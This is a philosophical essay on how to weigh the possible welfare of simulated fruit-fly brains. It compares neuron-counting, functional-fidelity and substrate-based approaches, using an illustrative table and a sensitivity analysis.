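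We can't observe a welfare range directly, so we estimate it from something observable, such as how much information a brain can process. Fischer and Sebo argue that this method relies on the assumption that the welfare states of the beings being compared have broadly similar structures, functions and origins. Animals seem to meet this condition fairly well. Flies and humans both have neurons that communicate through synapses, use them to avoid injury and find food, and inherited them from a common ancestor. Even so, Fischer and Sebo call simple proxies like neuron counts clearly unreliable for many purposes.

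If an AI system has welfare, its good and bad states might differ from ours in all three respects. The same amount of processing might then produce much more experience in a chip than in a brain, or much less, so we couldn't predict one from the other. The experiences might even differ so much in type that comparing their intensity makes no sense.

Fischer and Sebo still think it may be possible to compare welfare across substrates. Some experts once doubted that we could compare welfare between people, or between species, and in both cases researchers found enough in common to make rough comparisons. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since nobody has an independent measure of welfare to check those comparisons against. Rough comparisons may also be good enough. If we can save either an elephant or an ant from a burning house, we don't need to know exactly how much more the elephant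 can suffer.

Fischer and Sebo's other reasons help less with flies. Future AI systems might be able to describe their own experiences, and we might have some reason to believe them, but an accurate simulation of a fly, like a real fly, would be unable to talk. They also point out that welfare might consist of satisfied desires or other goods that are easier to observe than feelings. But Shiu's model has no hunger and responds to sugar the same way every time, so it would still be hard to say what it desires.

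Their conclusion is modest. They think the number of lives at stake makes the research worth doing even if it will probably fail.

### What a copied connectome shares with the animal

Fischer and Sebo discuss artificial systems in general, but a simulation copied from a connectome has more in common with an animal than most programs do. It has the animal's wiring and, as tests of Shiu's model show, some of its functions. It also indirectly shares the animal's origins, because evolution and the fly's development produced the wiring that the modeller copied.

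Evolution tends to remove idle neurons, and the 140,000 in a copied connectome have all been through that process, but the extra compartments, duplicated parts and smaller time steps that a programmer adds have not. So there is a decent argument that the number of represented neurons carries over from the animal to the copy, while the number of simulated units carries over only when it equals the number of represented neurons.

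This argument doesn't cover a trained controller, because the controller's units have no counterparts in the fly. It also gives little support to a network like Lu's, because a program drew the individual connections at random.

Even a good copy may lack the features that make us think a fly has welfare. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) proposes a way to combine different kinds of evidence for consciousness and gives a living fly a 0.913 probability of being conscious. The fly meets all the indicators about living organisms and most of those about interacting with its surroundings. It meets some computational indicators, such as integrating information and selecting what to attend to, but plausibly lacks others, such as a model of itself. A simulated fly could match the living one on every computational indicator and still fail those about living organisms, where the fly's evidence is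 strongest. The probability doesn't tell us how much weight a conscious simulation should get, but the comparison illustrates Fischer and Sebo's concern that evidence which works for animals may depend on something a program doesn't share.

### What each reason for counting neurons supports

The three main reasons for weighting animals by neuron count were that having more neurons makes an animal more intelligent, that it produces more experience, and that some capacities require a minimum number of neurons. None of these reasons directly justifies counting simulated units.

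If intelligence is what matters, we can test a simulation's abilities directly. Rethink Priorities lists several abilities that researchers have linked to consciousness or moral status. One is reversal learning, in which an animal that has learned which of two cues predicts a reward learns that the other cue now predicts it instead. Another is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two events separated by a delay. Shiu's model would fail both tests because nothing in it can learn, and adding more units of the same kind wouldn't help. A network of 1,000 units whose connections can change might pass.

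If more neurons mean more experience, we should count whatever produces the experience, but first we need to know what "more experience" means. Trammell (2024) argues in *Experience size* that experiences can differ in size as well as in intensity. Someone with two aching arms is worse off than someone with one aching arm, even if each arm hurts equally. Gaining sight in a blind eye widens a person's visual field without shrinking what they could already see. A human's pain could therefore count for more than a fly's equally intense pain because it fills a larger experience.

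Trammell and Fischer disagree most clearly about surgery that disconnects a person's two brain hemispheres. Both think the surgery produces two streams of experience, each of which feels one side of the body. Fischer thinks each stream has almost the same capacity for welfare as the whole person had, say 99%, so an ice bath would be 1.98 times as bad after the surgery. Trammell guesses that it would be 0.99 times as bad, because each experience is about half as big. Trammell also finds it suspicious that cutting up a brain should create so much extra capacity for welfare, when cutting it up far enough leaves a pile of neurons with none, and takes this to suggest that moral weight rises faster than in proportion to the number of neurons.

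In the comments on Trammell's post, St Jules objects that pain has several components and only the sensory one seems to be spread out over the body. The unpleasantness may not be spread out, since it involves some of the same brain structures as feeling rejected, which needn't hurt in any particular place. If so, a larger field of sensation wouldn't contain more suffering. Trammell replies that we often feel pain in one hand and not in the other, even if some unpleasantness has no location.

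Experience size is hard to measure in a fly, but we can already see that it doesn't track the number of units. Trammell distinguishes widening the visual field from sharpening it, and only widening it makes the experience larger. Dividing each neuron into 100 compartments would at best make the experience more precise. A simulation with no sense of smell would plausibly have a smaller experience than a living fly, even if the modeller replaced the missing neurons with the same number of units elsewhere.

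The argument from minimum capacity supports a pass-or-fail test for simulations, as it does for animals, but passing doesn't determine how much weight a simulation gets. Someone could give equal weight to everything that passes, so that a simulated fly that passed would count as much as a person. This would fit the view that all animals have equal capacities for welfare, which Fischer and Sebo attribute to Tatjana Višak.

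### Five simulations of one fly

The table applies simple proportion to five imaginary simulations of the same fly. The numbers are illustrative. The cell-type model has one unit for each of 8,000 types of neuron, and the controller is a network of 1,000 units trained to reproduce the fly's behavior. In the last row, every unit of the point-neuron model has a duplicate that always behaves identically.

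| Simulation | Simulated units | Weight by literal count (human = 1) | Represented neurons | Weight by represented neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 140,000 | 1 in 614,000 | 140,000 | 1 in 614,000 |
| 100 compartments per neuron | 14 million | 1 in 6,100 | 140,000 | 1 in 614,000 |
| One unit per cell type | 8,000 | 1 in 10.8 million | 140,000 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Trained controller | 1,000 | 1 in 86 million | 0, or undefined | 0, or undefined |
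| Point neurons, all duplicated | 280,000 | 1 in 307,000 | 140,000 | 1 in 614,000 |

If weight is proportional to the literal neuron count, the compartment model gets 14,000 times as much weight as the controller. The ratio shrinks to 118 if weight scales with the square root of the count, and to about 46 with Tomasik's exponent of 2/5. If weight rises faster than the number of neurons, as Trammell suspects, the ratio grows. Trammell doesn't propose an exponent, but 1.5 would make the ratio about 1.7 million.

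Counting represented neurons gives the same weight in four of the five rows, but it gives the cell-type model too much. That model gets the full weight of a fly even though each of its units stands for 17.5 cells on average and can't respond separately for each of them. The method also doesn't help with the controller, whose count of zero could reflect either a lack of welfare or just an unfamiliar design.

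### Four ways to weight them

One response is to skip the counting and give every simulation the weight of the animal it copies. The closest position in print is Sandberg's precautionary one. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes using analogy to judge how we treat them. Gizmodo quotes his suggestion that it might be best to assume an emulation "could have the same mental processes as what you're trying to emulate". According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he also considers it obvious that a human emulation's suffering is as bad as a human's.

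Assuming the most in this way prevents anyone from lowering a simulation's weight by programming it differently. It also adds little burden when the precaution is easy to take. For example, an experimenter who can test a simulated fly's escape response without activating its pain pathways has little reason to activate them.

If we give a crude simulation the full weight of a fly, a million copies of it outweigh one person, and people and living animals lose out when interests conflict. It's also unclear which programs the principle covers. In Cision's *Can software suffer?*, Sandberg describes an emulation as faithful enough to have essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain, which would exclude the controller and perhaps the cell-type model. But the quotation in Gizmodo refers to what the modeller is *trying* to emulate. Read literally, it would give a 1,000-unit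 network the weight of a fly if its designer meant it to be a fly, but not if an engineer had built the same network to steer a drone.

Someone could instead weight a simulation by the functions it preserves. No one seems to have worked this out for simulations, but Shriver's proposal to combine neuron counts with evidence about capacities comes close for animals. So does the work of Fischer's team at Rethink Priorities, which, as Trammell describes it, lists ways humans can feel good or bad and looks for evidence of each in other species. Fruit flies, for example, apparently show what look like symptoms of depression. We could use the same list to ask which items present in a living fly are also present in a simulated one.

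This seems the most sensible of the four approaches, because it gives a simulation credit for what it does rather than how it was written. Its main drawback is that we have to choose the functions and decide how much each one counts. The network built by Minnick and colleagues met their criterion for 7 of 15 pathways, so it might get 7/15 of a fly's weight. But they chose those pathways because biologists know what they do, and most of them may have nothing to do with welfare. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive when engineered actuators drive the body, while coordination needs stand-ins. A score averaged over behaviors would therefore depend on how many reflexes and coordinated actions were on the list. An average can also hide the absence of a function that is necessary for suffering. If a simulation reproduces everything about a fly except the process that makes anything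 feel bad, it can't suffer, and giving it 99% of a fly's weight would be badly wrong.

One could also refuse to compare across substrates. Fischer and Sebo explain this position without accepting it. They cite Christine Korsgaard's argument that each species has its own form of life, which sets the standard for how well its members' lives go. On this view, we can say that one elephant is doing better than another, but perhaps not that an elephant is doing better than an ant. If an elephant and an ant are too different to compare, a fly and a program may be as well.

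Refusing to compare avoids false precision and still allows some judgments. We could say that a simulated fly is worse off in one experiment than in another, because both states belong to the same simulation. But refusing to compare may be too cautious for a close copy of a fly, since the copy arguably has the fly's form of life. It also gives no guidance when the welfare of simulated flies conflicts with that of living ones, and people often end up treating what they can't quantify as zero.

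The remaining position is that the physical hardware matters and the program does not. It follows from neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. According to this theory, how conscious a system is depends on how strongly its physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. An ordinary processor has much the same causal structure whether it is simulating a fly or calculating a payroll, so supporters of the theory expect even a perfect simulation of a brain on a conventional computer to have little or no consciousness.

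On this view, all five simulations in the table would get about the same weight if they ran on the same chip, and no programming trick that changes the number of units would affect that weight. But the fly's weight could rise enormously if its program were moved to a chip with a physical circuit for each neuron, even if every simulated cell fired exactly as before. Tomasik takes almost the opposite view, that a mind's physical features matter little compared with the algorithm it runs. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's replacement argument will also find it hard to believe that the same pattern of activity is conscious on one chip and not on another.

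Integrated information theory doesn't support counting processors or transistors either. The number of processing lanes on Ye's chip, for example, doesn't measure how integrated the chip is. The theory's measure is impractical to calculate for anything as complicated as a processor or a fly's brain. A philosopher commenting on Trammell's post notes that Adam Pautz has criticized the theory's notion of an "amount" of consciousness as ambiguous and potentially incoherent. Trammell asked in reply whether the theory attributes more or less experience to two disconnected hemispheres than to an intact brain. One would need to know this before using the theory's measure as a weight.

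### Deciding with a 14,000-fold range

A range this wide may not affect a decision. Suppose a laboratory can either spare each simulated fly in a group one unit of suffering or give one person one unit of benefit. If the flies have welfare, their total outweighs the person's once there are more than 6,100 of them by the highest count in the table, or more than 86 million by the lowest nonzero count. The choice among nonzero counts therefore matters only when the number of flies is between those two thresholds.

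Fischer and Sebo recommend this kind of check, called a sensitivity analysis, for uncertain comparisons in general. The simulation may also have no welfare. If we think there is a 1% chance that it has any, and multiply the benefit by that chance, the two limits rise to about 610,000 and 8.6 billion flies.

Some people would put the chance that a simulation is conscious far lower. In September 2026, videos circulated of simulated fly brains that appeared to play the video games Beat Saber and Doom, and one Reddit user compared the experiments to torture. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The network in the Beat Saber video, for example, had been trained too heavily on one song to play others, and made little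 use of its visual input. For anyone as confident as Mineault, the probability of consciousness matters much more than which neurons to count.

When the decision does depend on the count, an average of the answers can come mostly from the method we trust less. Suppose we have 90% confidence in counting represented neurons and 10% in counting units. The average weight for the compartment model is then about 18 millionths, 11 times what we get from represented neurons alone. Almost all of that average comes from counting units, because that method produces the larger number.

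It seems better to decide first which counts belong in the average. We have good reason to leave out a count that rises when a programmer adds numerical compartments or duplicates units, because these changes don't affect what any neuron in the simulated fly does. Leaving it out also removes an incentive for companies to merge compartments, which could cut the official weight of a compartment model by 99% if a regulator used literal counts.

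After this step, the point-neuron, compartment and duplicated models all have the same upper limit, the weight of one living fly. A decision-maker can start from that limit and reduce the weight for functions the simulation lacks. For the cell-type model, the plausible range is 8,000 to 140,000 neurons, a factor of 17.5. The controller has no useful count, so the only option is to test what it can do.

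We can make many decisions without a weight. If two versions of an experiment cost the same and are equally informative, but one of them activates a simulated fly's pain pathways, we can choose the other knowing only that pain is bad. Fischer and Sebo similarly note that when a policy can help some beings without harming others, we may only need to know whether their experiences are good or bad, not how intense they are.

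### Standards for the fidelity of a simulation

Reducing a simulation's weight for missing functions requires a standard for judging how faithful the simulation is. In March 2026, Eon Systems said it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of brain emulations and uploads, and expected to share it in the "medium-term future". As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the framework had been published. Sandberg may have some influence on it, since Eon Systems lists him as an advisor.

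Nobody else has produced an agreed standard either. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no single benchmark will settle what makes an emulation successful. They suggest a set of tests that could include predicting neural activity, checking the behavior of a simulated body, and seeing whether interventions, such as switching neurons on with light, have the same effects in the model as in the animal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compares 12 simulations on 10 aspects of biological fidelity. The simulations do well on connectivity, but few have had their behavior tested much.

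The strictest proposal comes from the Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes research on brain emulation. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that completing a task is the wrong test because, as in the worm-fly hybrid, the body's controllers may produce most of the behavior. It says the neurons in a successful emulation should fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, even when the fly isn't doing anything in particular. Shiu's model would fail that test, since none of its cells fires without input. The foundation also asks whether an upload has the memories of a particular individual. That is a reasonable requirement for an upload, but it matters less for moral weight, because a fly that has lost its memories can presumably still suffer.

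Most of these tests judge a model at only one level of detail, but setting a weight that depends on fidelity requires measuring how much is lost as a model gets simpler. *ApproxBrain* (2026) attempts something like this for a model of fly walking with 4,604 neurons. Researchers stimulate one descending neuron in the model and score how rhythmically the motor neurons respond, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as adequate. *ApproxBrain* keeps that threshold but also treats the score as a continuous measure of quality, so that researchers can plot it against the resources needed to run the model. Its baseline is a published circuit of 148 neurons, made up of the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three others.

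If the small circuit keeps the rhythm as well as the full model does, counting neurons would give it 3% of the full model's weight, while a fidelity score for this one function would give it the same weight as the full model. Neither figure seems right as a measure of welfare. A walking rhythm probably has little to do with how a fly feels, and a curve like this would be much more useful for deciding moral weight if it showed, for example, how the fly responds to injury. Researchers would first have to agree on which of a fly's responses are signs of feeling rather than reflexes, and they haven't yet done so even for living flies.
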